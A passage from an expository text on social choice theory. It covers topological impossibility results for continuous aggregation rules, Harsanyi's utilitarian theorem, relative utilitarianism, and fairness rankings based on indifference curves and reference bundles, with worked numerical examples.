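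The result extends to all the smooth preferences in her theorem, because a rule for them with the three properties would give a rule for the circle with the same properties. We would apply the rule to people with linear preferences and look only at society's arrow at one fixed policy. With three or more goods, the circle becomes a sphere, and the number of turns becomes the number of times one sphere wraps around another.

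### Continuous rules without anonymity

Without anonymity, each person has their own number of turns, and the numbers must add up to 1. A dictator has 1 and everyone else has 0. Lauwers's (1999) survey, *Topological Social Choice*, gives a less extreme example. Let d be the distance between the tips of Ann's and Bob's arrows, which is 0 if they agree and 2 if they want opposite directions. The rule multiplies Ann's arrow by d and Bob's by 2 − d, adds them, and takes the direction of the sum. It is continuous and satisfies the Pareto condition.

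Ann is not a dictator under this rule. If the two directions are 30 degrees apart, society's direction is about 22 degrees from hers and 8 from Bob's. But when they want opposite directions, society's is the same as Ann's. If Ann's direction is fixed and Bob's turns all the way around, society's is never more than 30 degrees from Ann's. If Bob's is fixed and Ann's turns all the way around, society's does too. Ann can therefore obtain any social direction by misstating her own, and Bob cannot.

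Every continuous rule that satisfies the Pareto condition has exactly one such person. With at least three people, such a rule also cannot meet a mild safeguard against minority power, which is that society never sides with one person when all the others want the exact opposite. Suppose a rule did meet it. Let everyone except Carol want to go east, and let Carol's preferred direction turn once around the circle. By the Pareto condition, society could go west only when Carol wants to, and the safeguard rules that out. Society's direction never points west, so it cannot go all the way around, and Carol's number is 0. By the same argument everyone else's number is 0, but the numbers have to add up to 1. Majority voting meets this safeguard, so no extension of it to all directions can be continuous and satisfy the Pareto condition.

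Chichilnisky proved in 1982 that, under a further mild condition, any continuous rule that satisfies the Pareto condition can be continuously deformed into a dictatorship. Lauwers warns that the deformation may be wild, which makes the result hard to interpret. In the example, we could deform the rule into Ann's dictatorship even though society often sides more with Bob.

### Preferences that can shrink to a point

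Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, showed that if a set of preferences is connected and not too irregular, continuous, anonymous rules that respect unanimity exist for every number of people exactly when the set is contractible. A set is contractible if we can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving it. A disk is contractible, but a circle is not, because it would have to tear. Weinberger (2001), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, showed that if the set is built from finitely many simple pieces, it must be contractible for such a rule to exist for even one number of people, such as two.

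Convex sets are contractible, because every point can move in a straight line to one chosen point of the set. "Convex" here describes the set of preferences, not the preferences in it. If the set is convex, society can average people's preferences. The average is continuous, does not depend on who holds which preference, and equals the common preference when all agree. If the set is contractible but not convex, we can average in a larger convex set and then continuously push the result back into the original set. For example, the directions between east and north form a quarter of a circle. The average of two different directions lies inside the circle, and we can push it outward to the arc.

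If residents have linear preferences over libraries, parks and sports fields, with positive weights that add up to 1 for each person, the set of possible weights is a triangle without its edges. This set is convex, so the average of the residents' weights also lies in it. For the three residents who produced Condorcet's cycle earlier, the average gives each good the same weight. On this domain, any rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition has a dictator, and averaging avoids one by violating IIA. Like the rule that takes the median for each good separately, it can change society's ranking of libraries and parks even when no resident's ranking of the two has changed.

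Chichilnisky remarked in her 1983 paper that Arrow's theorem needs preferences that are not monotone, because no reasonable definition of monotonicity allows Condorcet's three rankings. The same three residents are a counterexample, since they always want more of every good.

With only two goods and positive weights, the median ratio satisfies both IIA and continuity, along with anonymity and the Pareto condition.

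Contractibility guarantees that a rule exists, but the rule may not be sensible. Suppose people may want to go in any direction except exactly north. The possible directions form a circle without one point, which is contractible, and society can average the compass bearings, measured clockwise from north. This rule is continuous and anonymous, and it respects unanimity. But if Ann's bearing is 1 degree and Bob's is 359 degrees, the average is 180 degrees, so society goes due south although both want to go almost due north.

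Convex preferences in the economist's sense can also form a contractible set. With Euclidean preferences, society can adopt the preference of someone whose ideal point is the average of everyone's. Whether this rule is continuous depends on how we measure the distance between preferences. If two Euclidean preferences have different ideal points, however close, their arrows point in opposite directions at any policy between the two, so the preferences are far apart by the measure that compares arrows everywhere. In *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* (1991), Chichilnisky used a measure that compares rankings instead. Roughly, two preferences are close if, whenever one ranks x at least as high as y, the other ranks something near x at least as high as something near y. She showed that, under this measure, the set of all strictly convex preferences is contractible. So convexity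 helps here, although it does not prevent a dictator under IIA when there are several public goods.

### Arrow's theorem from the same equation

Yuliy Baryshnikov's *Unifying impossibility theorems* (1993) gives a topological proof of Arrow's theorem that does not assume the aggregation rule is continuous. Lauwers explains the proof as follows for three alternatives A, B and C with no ties.

The six possible pairwise comparisons of A, B and C (A above B, B above A, and so on) can be drawn as six points. Each of the six rankings contains three comparisons, so it can be drawn as a filled triangle joining the corresponding points. Two triangles stay empty because their comparisons form a cycle. One has A above B, B above C and C above A, and the other has the reverse. The filled triangles form a ring, which can be treated as a circle for this purpose.

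The same construction works for profiles, with a point for each way people can divide over a pair, such as "only Ann prefers B to C". By IIA, each point determines one social comparison. Since society's ranking is transitive, points that occur together in one profile determine comparisons that occur together in one ranking. The rule is therefore a continuous map between the two spaces.

We can now follow a loop through three points: at the first, everyone prefers A to B; at the second, everyone prefers C to A; and at the third, only Ann prefers B to C. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three would give Ann a cycle, so her loop goes around the hole in her space of preferences. The other voters' loops don't go around the hole in theirs, because their three comparisons form the ranking C, A, B. By the Pareto condition, society prefers A to B and C to A. If it also prefers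 B to C, its loop goes around the hole once, and Ann's number is 1. Otherwise society has the ranking C, A, B, and Ann's number is 0.

If everyone goes around the hole together, the Pareto condition makes society go around it once. The individual numbers again add up to 1, so exactly one person can make society rank B above C when everyone else ranks C above B. The first half of Arrow's proof shows that this person is a dictator. Both theorems thus come from the same equation. Chichilnisky's anonymity would make all the numbers equal, and Arrow's non-dictatorship would make them all zero, so they couldn't add up to 1 in either case.

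Single-peaked preferences break the ring of triangles. If B lies between A and C, nobody ranks B last, which rules out the rankings A, C, B and C, A, B. The triangles for these two rankings are neighbors, so removing them leaves a strip of four that can shrink to a point.

With more alternatives, the ring becomes a sphere whose dimension is two less than the number of alternatives. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) extends the method to that theorem, which links truthful voting to dictatorship.

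### Total indifference

The proof for the circle assumes that society always wants to go in some direction. Society could instead be indifferent between all policies when Ann and Bob want opposite things. Chichilnisky excluded this outcome because it would leave the problem of social choice unresolved. She also showed that allowing it makes no difference if total indifference is isolated, meaning that no other preference is close to it. Society has a direction when Ann and Bob agree, and a continuous rule cannot jump from there to an isolated outcome as their directions turn.

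Michel Le Breton and José Uriarte pointed out in 1990 that the conclusion depends on this choice. Shortening an arrow does not change the ranking it represents until its length reaches zero, so one can also treat every preference as arbitrarily close to total indifference. The rule that adds the arrows, and makes society totally indifferent when they cancel, is then continuous and anonymous and respects unanimity. But continuity no longer excludes much, because society may still turn from nearly north to nearly south after a tiny change in Bob's direction, as long as it passes through total indifference in between.

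*A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) considers rankings of finitely many alternatives, with ties allowed, and replaces continuity with a condition called face-monotonicity. If people replace some of their strict preferences with ties, society's ranking may change only by replacing strict preferences with ties. An anonymous rule that respects unanimity can satisfy this condition only if each connected part of the set of permitted rankings is contractible. The set of all rankings except total indifference is a sphere, so no such rule exists for it.

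Adding total indifference fills the hole, since any ranking turns into it if we add enough ties. Society could then adopt the most detailed ranking that can be reached from everyone's by adding ties. This rule meets all three conditions but is a poor one. If Ann's ranking is A, B, C and Bob's is C, A, B, the only ranking that can be reached from both is total indifference, although both prefer A to B.

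### Should the rule be continuous?

Chichilnisky defends continuity as a kind of stability, because we observe people's preferences only approximately and a small error should not change the outcome drastically. Lauwers finds this natural when the alternatives are quantities, because nobody can tell very similar quantities or preferences apart. With a list of candidates, however, two preferences are either the same or clearly different. If no two different preferences count as close, every rule is continuous and the condition excludes nothing. Baigent and Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice*, called for fundamental principles to justify both the condition and the measure of closeness.

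The problem also arises when there are only finitely many options. In a 1997 example by Baryshnikov, a group chooses one of several picnic sites around a lake, and each person names a favorite. If one person switches to a neighboring site, the group's choice may move by at most one site. No anonymous rule that respects unanimity meets this requirement if there are more than twice as many sites as people. For two people, five sites are enough to make it impossible.

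A better objection is that some jumps do little harm. Suppose Ann wants to go east and Bob turns from one degree north of west to one degree south of it. If society adds their arrows, its direction jumps by 179 degrees. But both before and after the jump, a step of one unit in society's direction moves each of them less than 0.01 units in the direction they want, so neither has reason to care which way society goes. Averaging compass bearings is much worse when people may also want to go exactly north. If Ann's bearing is 1 degree and Bob's turns by one degree, from 0 to 359, society's direction jumps from almost north to due south, almost opposite to what each of them wants. Continuity excludes both rules, although a small error can do serious damage only under the second.

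## Measuring social welfare

A council that decides only once can pick an unbeaten policy or a best lottery, but judging whether a given reform makes society better off requires a ranking of all social states. Nearly all the theorems about rankings in the previous sections assume IIA, so economists who want a ranking usually drop IIA and use more information than how people rank the two states being compared. For lotteries, they typically use the strength of people's preferences, and for goods, they use the shape of people's indifference curves.

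### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) assumed that every person has an expected-utility preference over lotteries and that society does too. He added one condition, Pareto indifference, which requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. He proved that society's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant:

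u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Suppose Ann and Bob are the only residents of a town that can build a pool, a theater, both or neither. Ann cares only about the pool and Bob only about the theater, and each has a utility of 1 if they get what they want and 0 otherwise. Let society's utility be 0 if the town builds nothing, 3 if it builds only the pool and 2 if it builds only the theater. What must society's utility be if the town builds both?

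One lottery gives an even chance of both buildings or neither, and a second gives an even chance of the pool alone or the theater alone. Under either lottery, Ann has a 50% chance of a pool and Bob has a 50% chance of a theater. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the lotteries, so society must be too. The second lottery has a social utility of 2.5, so building both must have a social utility of 5. Society's utility is therefore three times Ann's plus twice Bob's. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a whole proof out of comparisons like this one.

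The general argument depends on convexity. Each lottery gives Ann and Bob a pair of expected utilities. Lotteries form a convex set, so these pairs do too. Here they fill the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). By Pareto indifference, lotteries with the same pair have the same social utility, so we can draw social utility as a height above each point of the square. Since society has an expected-utility preference, the height at the midpoint of any two points is the average of their heights, and the same holds for other mixtures. The heights therefore form a flat surface, which means that social utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities plus a constant. Without lotteries, the town would have only the four outcomes, and no two of them give the same pair of utilities. Pareto indifference would then never apply, and society could assign any utility to building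 both.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, but strong Pareto makes them all positive. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark 2024) explains that the weights are unique if, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. In the example, only Ann cares whether the town builds just the pool or nothing.

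Both assumptions about society can be challenged. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the even chance of both buildings or neither, because Ann and Bob then always end up equally well off. Pareto indifference rules out this preference because it depends only on each person's separate chances. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that society's preferences follow expected utility. If Ann and Bob have equal weights, society is indifferent between the pool alone and the theater alone. Expected utility then requires society to be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss between the two, although only the coin toss gives both people a chance.

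### One profile at a time

Harsanyi's theorem allows everyone to have a positive weight. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi's conditions concern a single profile, while IIA restricts how society's ranking may differ between profiles.

The weights may therefore change whenever anybody's preferences do. Börgers and Choo (2017) give two examples in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*. Society might consider it bad taste to prefer *a* to *b*, and so give almost no weight to anyone who does. Or it might protect minorities by giving extra weight to people whose preferences are unusual. Both practices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions in every profile.

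The weights also depend on how we scale each person's utilities. If we double all of Ann's utilities, we have to halve her weight, so a weight of 3 for Ann and 2 for Bob does not by itself mean that Ann counts for more.

We could choose weights and scales for every profile to obtain a social welfare function. If there are at least four alternatives and all weights are positive, this function must violate IIA. As we saw, the theorem of Schmeidler and Kalai leaves only rules that copy one person's preference, and these violate strong Pareto.

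Harsanyi's argument also needs expected utility. Brandl and Brandt point out that Pareto indifference, even in stronger forms, does not guarantee that society's SSB utility is a weighted sum of individuals' SSB utilities, as Fishburn and Gehrlein showed in 1987. As an example of such a sum, suppose Ann's utilities for the pool, the theater and the museum are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 0.1. If we add their SSB utilities, society prefers the theater to the pool by 0.9, the pool to the museum by 0.9 and the theater to the museum by 1.8.

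If society uses 2 instead of 1.8, its preference is no longer a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's, because in any such sum the third number equals the other two added together. It still satisfies Pareto indifference, since Ann and Bob are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over these buildings. It also satisfies strong Pareto, because the change is too small to reverse any preference they share.

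Adding IIA closes this gap for the pairwise-comparison preferences in Brandl and Brandt's theorem about pairwise utilitarianism.

### Relative utilitarianism

The simplest way to fix the weights is to scale each person's utilities so that their best alternative gets 1 and their worst gets 0, and then add the scaled utilities. This rule, called relative utilitarianism, produced the totals in the earlier example in which Ann, Bob and Carol together favored the theater. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

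As we saw, ranking by such totals violates IIA. The reason is that a person's scale depends on all the alternatives. Suppose Ann and Bob rank three buildings as follows:

| | Pool | Theater | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

Society prefers the pool to the theater. Now the architects add a parking lot to the museum, next to Ann's house. She already liked the museum least, and now she likes it much less. She used to be indifferent between the theater and a lottery with a 40% chance of the pool and a 60% chance of the museum. Now the chance of the pool has to be 70%, so her utility for the theater rises to 0.7:

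| | Pool | Theater | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 |

Society now prefers the theater to the pool, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about those two, and both still rank the museum last. Ann's stronger dislike of the museum has reduced her influence on the choice between the other buildings. Karni and Weymark note that adding an alternative can have the same effect. If the town proposes a stadium that becomes one person's favorite, that person's preferences among the older proposals count for less. They call such reversals "arguably an unsatisfactory feature" of the rule and compare the rule with the Borda count.

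A weaker kind of independence still holds. An alternative is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other alternatives. For example, the town might consider a small theater with a paddling pool, which Ann and Bob both find as good as an even chance of the pool or the theater. Adding it cannot change anybody's best or worst utility, so it does not affect how society ranks the other alternatives. That ranking also stays the same if people change their minds about which lottery is as good as the small theater, as long as they still agree on one.

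Dhillon and Mertens gave up the rest of IIA because it prevents society from using comparisons with other alternatives to measure strength of preference.

### From weights that vary to equal weights

Börgers and Choo explain which further conditions lead from Harsanyi's theorem to relative utilitarianism. Suppose society shifts probability from Ann's favorite alternative to her least favorite, does the opposite for Bob, and affects nobody else. The rate at which society would accept such trades shows how much weight it gives Ann relative to Bob. Under relative utilitarianism, one percentage point for Ann always trades for one percentage point for Bob.

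Besides strong Pareto, they assume three conditions:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. This excludes the extra weight for unusual preferences, which depends on what everyone else wants.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same if a person changes their mind only about a redundant alternative.
- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone alike.

With at least three people, separability implies that each person's weight depends only on their own preference. We can change Ann's preference into any other by altering her utility for one alternative at a time. For each step, we can find a profile in which everyone else is indifferent among that alternative, Ann's best and Ann's worst. The alternative is then redundant, so by invariance the step does not affect her weight. Her weight is therefore the same whatever she prefers, so bad taste cannot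 lower it. By anonymity, all weights are equal.

Their theorem requires more than six alternatives per person and covers only a set of profiles in which no two people have identical preferences, though some of these profiles come arbitrarily close to any profile in which nobody is completely indifferent. They write that it is an open question whether there is a natural version for all profiles.

*Extended Pareto rules and relative utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1998) gives an earlier derivation of relative utilitarianism, using a condition that also applies to groups. Roughly, combining a subgroup's preferences first and then treating it as one person should not change the final result. *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) refuted one of the theorems in this derivation. According to Karni and Weymark, it remains open whether Dhillon's characterization of relative utilitarianism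 is correct. The other derivations of the rule do not use the refuted theorem.

Karni and Weymark get equal weights without comparing profiles. They add to Harsanyi's conditions that society must be indifferent between two lotteries if only two people care which is chosen, they disagree, and their preferences are equally strong on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose only Ann and Bob care, and moving from the first lottery to the second raises Ann's utility by 0.2 and lowers Bob's by 0.2. Society's utility then changes by 0.2 times Ann's weight minus 0.2 times Bob's. This change must be zero, so the weights are equal.

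Relative utilitarianism is not continuous in Chichilnisky's sense. For instance, let Ann's utilities for the pool, the theater and the museum be 1, 0.51 and 0, and Bob's 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are 1, 1.01 and 1, so the theater is best and the others tie for last. If Ann's utility for the theater falls to 0.49, the theater becomes worst and the others tie for first. This change in ranking does little harm, because the totals are almost equal before and after it.

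Once utilities are on the scale from 0 to 1, we can combine them in ways other than adding them up. *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont 2013) gives conditions for a rule that ranks lotteries by the utility of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next-worst-off. In the town with a pool for Ann and a theater for Bob, the rule ranks the coin toss, which gives each of them 0.5, above either building alone, which leaves someone with 0. This agrees with Diamond, so society no longer has an expected-utility preference. The rule also violates IIA. In the museum example, the redesign raises the lowest utility for the theater from 0.4 to 0.7 while the lowest for the pool stays at 0.5, so the theater moves above the pool.

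### Is a sum of utilities a sum of well-being?

Harsanyi regarded his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that the theorem doesn't show that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure well-being, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. These utilities are a convenient way to represent someone's choices between lotteries, but other numbers represent the same choices.

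Suppose we could measure well-being, and each person's utility were its square root. Giving Ann and Bob 5 units of well-being each produces a total utility of 4.47, while giving 10 units to one and nothing to the other produces 3.16. Society would prefer the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this preference is prioritarian, because it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. On their reading, the theorem links society's attitude to inequality to the attitude each person should have toward risks to their own well-being. If people should be neutral toward these risks, the result is utilitarianism, and if they should be cautious, it is prioritarianism.

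Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the utilitarian reading by starting with an observer who already ranks outcomes by total well-being. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies expected utility and the Pareto condition, and prove that the observer's measure of well-being must then be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for each person. In the square-root example, an observer who ranks by total well-being finds 5 units each as good as a coin toss that gives all 10 to Ann or all 10 to Bob. But Ann and Bob both prefer the 5 units, so the observer violates the Pareto condition. The argument applies only to utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's conditions for risky choices. Others can reply that total well-being matters even when people are cautious.

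Greaves (2017) takes up the same objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report her suggestion that it may be indeterminate what counts as an equal difference in well-being. Similarly, "twice the size" may refer to a box's sides or its volume, and we can choose which. We could then reasonably use utility to define equal differences in well-being, which would make the utilitarian reading true.

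Philosophers also disagree about how Harsanyi's theorem relates to comparisons of welfare between people. John Broome argued that the theorem presupposes them, Richard Jeffrey argued that we can derive them from its result, and Jacob Nebel has recently argued that neither is right. Harsanyi wrote that a rational person must act as if making such comparisons, even without enough facts to make them objectively. Under this interpretation, the weights describe the trade-offs a planner is willing to make but do not show that those trade-offs are correct.

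### What indifference curves add

The arguments about lotteries do not help us compare two distributions of bread and wine if we know only how people rank bundles. With one good, we can compare people by the size of their slices, as in the cake example. With two goods, Ann may have more bread and Bob more wine, so we need a way to decide who has more overall. We can use their indifference curves to do this without any measure of utility.

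In *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003) asked how much of these curves a ranking must consider. They kept the Pareto condition and the usual assumptions about private goods, but weakened IIA in several ways. In the table, society's ranking of two allocations may depend on how people rank them and on the additional information in the left column. Each person's indifference curves are the ones through the bundles they receive in the two allocations.

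| Additional information | Result |
|---|---|
| The slopes of the curves at the two bundles | Dictator |
| The parts of the curves that lie within the smallest stock that makes both allocations feasible | Dictator |
| The parts of the curves within a fixed distance of the two bundles | A rule without a dictator exists, but no anonymous one |
| The point where each curve crosses a fixed ray from zero | An anonymous rule exists |
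| The whole curves | An anonymous rule exists |

As in the earlier theorem for private goods, the dictator's preferences determine the social ranking of allocations in which everyone receives something. Slopes alone are usually enough to tell whether an allocation is efficient, but they do not help here. Replacing the smallest stock in the second row with one a thousand times as large does not help either.

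The non-dictatorial rule in the third row is unattractive because society follows Ann's preferences unless her indifference curves at both allocations lie entirely within a tiny box near zero. Bob therefore decides only when Ann has next to nothing in either allocation. A fair ranking needs information about points further from the allocations, though one point on each indifference curve can be enough.

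Other rankings depend on whole indifference curves. Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet constructed several, including some for people with unequal skills. Using whole curves allows for additional principles of fairness.

### Comparing people by their share of the stock

Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed the idea behind the fourth row in 1978. We choose a reference bundle, such as the total stock of goods, and ask what share of it each person would find exactly as good as their own bundle. Society then prefers the allocation in which the lowest share is higher.

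Suppose Ann and Bob divide 10 loaves and 10 glasses of wine. Ann always values a loaf as much as three glasses, and Bob always values a glass as much as three loaves. We can so score Ann's bundles by three times the number of loaves plus the number of glasses, and Bob's by the number of loaves plus three times the number of glasses. Either would score 40 if given the whole stock.

| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Ann's share | Bob's bundle | Bob's share |
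|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | (5, 5) | 50% | (5, 5) | 50% |
| After trading | (8, 2) | 65% | (2, 8) | 65% |
| p | (7, 4) | 62.5% | (3, 6) | 52.5% |
| q | (6, 2) | 50% | (4, 8) | 70% |

For instance, Ann scores 3 × 8 + 2 = 26 after trading, the same as she would with 6.5 loaves and 6.5 glasses, so her share is 65%. Society ranks this allocation first and p second, while equal division and q tie. If we break ties by the next-lowest share, q comes third, and the ranking satisfies strong Pareto.

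The ranking treats Ann and Bob alike, and it always places an allocation higher when everyone gets a better bundle. It does not require measuring how happy bread makes anyone. But it depends on bundles that nobody receives or could receive. For example, giving Ann and Bob 65% of the stock each would take 13 loaves and 13 glasses, which is more than the stock. As Bossert and Weymark note, a method based on such bundles need not satisfy the independence condition for choices, which covers only preferences over feasible alternatives.

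It also violates the IIA condition for rankings. Ann gets more of both goods in p than in q, and Bob gets more of both in q than in p. Their preferences between these two allocations therefore can't change, so under IIA society's ranking of them can't change either. But suppose Ann comes to value a loaf at seven glasses instead of three. The whole stock is now worth 80 glasses to her and her bundle in q is worth 44, so her share in q rises to 55%. The lowest share in p is still Bob's 52.5%, so society now prefers q.

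The choice of reference bundle also matters. If we keep the original tastes but measure shares of a stock of 10 loaves and 20 glasses, Ann's share is 50% and Bob's is 30% in p, and each has 40% in q. Society again prefers q. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest that the reference could be the available resources or reflect some notion of equity, but their conditions do not determine which reference to use.

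### Transfers to people who have less

Under a simpler fairness principle that avoids reference bundles, moving some goods from a person who has more of every good to one who has less counts as an improvement, as long as the richer person still has more of everything afterward. This principle requires no information about preferences, but Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy showed in 2003 that it conflicts with the Pareto condition when preferences differ.

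Using Ann's and Bob's tastes from above, consider these four allocations. The scores only show how each person ranks their own bundles.

| Allocation | Ann's bundle | Ann's score | Bob's bundle | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 9) | 21 | (1, 6) | 19 |
| b | (3, 9) | 18 | (2, 6) | 20 |
| c | (6, 1) | 19 | (9, 4) | 21 |
| d | (6, 2) | 20 | (9, 3) | 18 |

In *a*, Ann has more of both goods than Bob. If she gives him a loaf, the result is *b*, where she still has more of both, so *b* is better than *a*. Both people prefer *c* to *b*, so *c* is better than *b*. In *c*, Bob has more of both goods than Ann. If he gives her a glass, the result is *d*, where he still has more of both, so *d* is better than *c*. But both people prefer *a* to *d*, so *a* is better than *d*, which makes the ranking a cycle.

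The cycle arises because each transfer moves the good that the giver values more than the recipient does. Ann gives up a loaf, which is worth three glasses to her but only a third of a glass to Bob. Bob gives up a glass, which is worth three loaves to him but only a third of a loaf to Ann. Because each transfer is wasteful, the Pareto condition lets us replace the result with an allocation that is better for both and in which the other person is richer.

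This conflict does not depend on IIA, because Ann and Bob have the same preferences throughout. Giving up IIA therefore does not resolve it, and we have to weaken either the Pareto condition or the transfer principle.

The ranking by shares of 10 loaves and 10 glasses satisfies the Pareto condition. The lowest share is 47.5% in *a* and *c*, and 45% in *b* and *d*, so both transfers make things worse by this ranking. In *b*, Ann still has more of everything than Bob, but her share is 45% and his is 50%, because she has little bread, which is what she cares about. A smaller transfer of half a loaf from Ann to Bob in *a* would be an improvement, because each would then have 48.75%.

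Other versions of the transfer principle are compatible with the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider transfers only between people with the same tastes. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same tastes and both prefer Ann's bundle. Under this principle, society should approve of a change that makes her worse off and him better off, as long as both still prefer her bundle. They show that an anonymous ranking can satisfy this principle along with strong Pareto. Ranking by shares also counts transfers between people with different tastes as improvements if everyone holds the two goods in the same proportion as the reference bundle, because the person with more goods then also has the larger share.

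This protects the poor less than the original principle does, since few people have exactly the same tastes. Someone who thinks that what people have matters more than how much they like it might prefer to weaken the Pareto condition, but would then have to defend rejecting some changes that everybody wants, such as the one from *b* to *c*.

### Hidden comparisons

Both methods compare how well off different people are, although the preferences they start from contain no such comparison. Relative utilitarianism assumes that the difference between the best and the worst alternative matters equally to everyone. Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 1, even if Ann hardly cares which building the town chooses and Bob's job depends on it. The ranking by shares assumes that someone whose bundle is as good as 45% of the stock is worse off than someone whose bundle is as good as 50%, even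 if the second person is ill and gets little out of life.

Karni and Weymark make this assumption openly, calling their measure of strength of preference a normative judgment. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who gave ethical grounds for treating people as equally capable of satisfaction. The assumption has some appeal for public decisions, because a council that gave more weight to stronger feelings would favor anyone who could convince it that theirs were strong. It is harder to accept when the council can see that people's needs differ greatly.

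The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues for comparing happiness directly. He adopts the unit proposed by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This removes the need for arbitrary scales. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, measured this way, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement in circumstances, such as a higher income, so a society that maximizes total well-being would direct resources to sensitive people.

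### Should a welfare ranking satisfy IIA?

The museum example shows what IIA protects against. A planner who wants the theater could get it by proposing a museum that Ann hates. We could prevent this by scaling utilities between the best and worst alternatives anyone could conceivably face, instead of those on the current list. Adding or removing proposals would then have no effect, but the choice between the pool and the theater would depend on how people feel about things like eternal youth or famine, which would be hard to find out.

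The information about goods is easier to obtain, because economists can estimate indifference curves from what people buy at different prices. But Fleurbaey and colleagues' results imply that any anonymous ranking that satisfies the Pareto condition needs information about bundles far from those in the allocations we are comparing, where estimates are least reliable.

The case for IIA is fairly strong for a vote, because voters have to know in advance what counts and nobody should be able to change the result by adding a proposal that has no chance of winning. But the aim of measuring welfare is to find out how well off people are, and there is no obvious reason to ignore evidence about that just because it concerns a third alternative. With several goods, such evidence is also the only part of people's preferences that shows whether Ann's bundle is worth as much to her as Bob's is to him.

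Giving up IIA therefore seems reasonable here, but it allows many rankings, and preferences alone do not determine which is right. A planner can partly avoid this problem by checking whether a conclusion holds for every plausible reference bundle or scale. Trading from equal division passes this test because it makes both Ann and Bob better off. The comparison between p and q fails it because the result depends on whether the reference bundle contains 10 or 20 glasses of wine.
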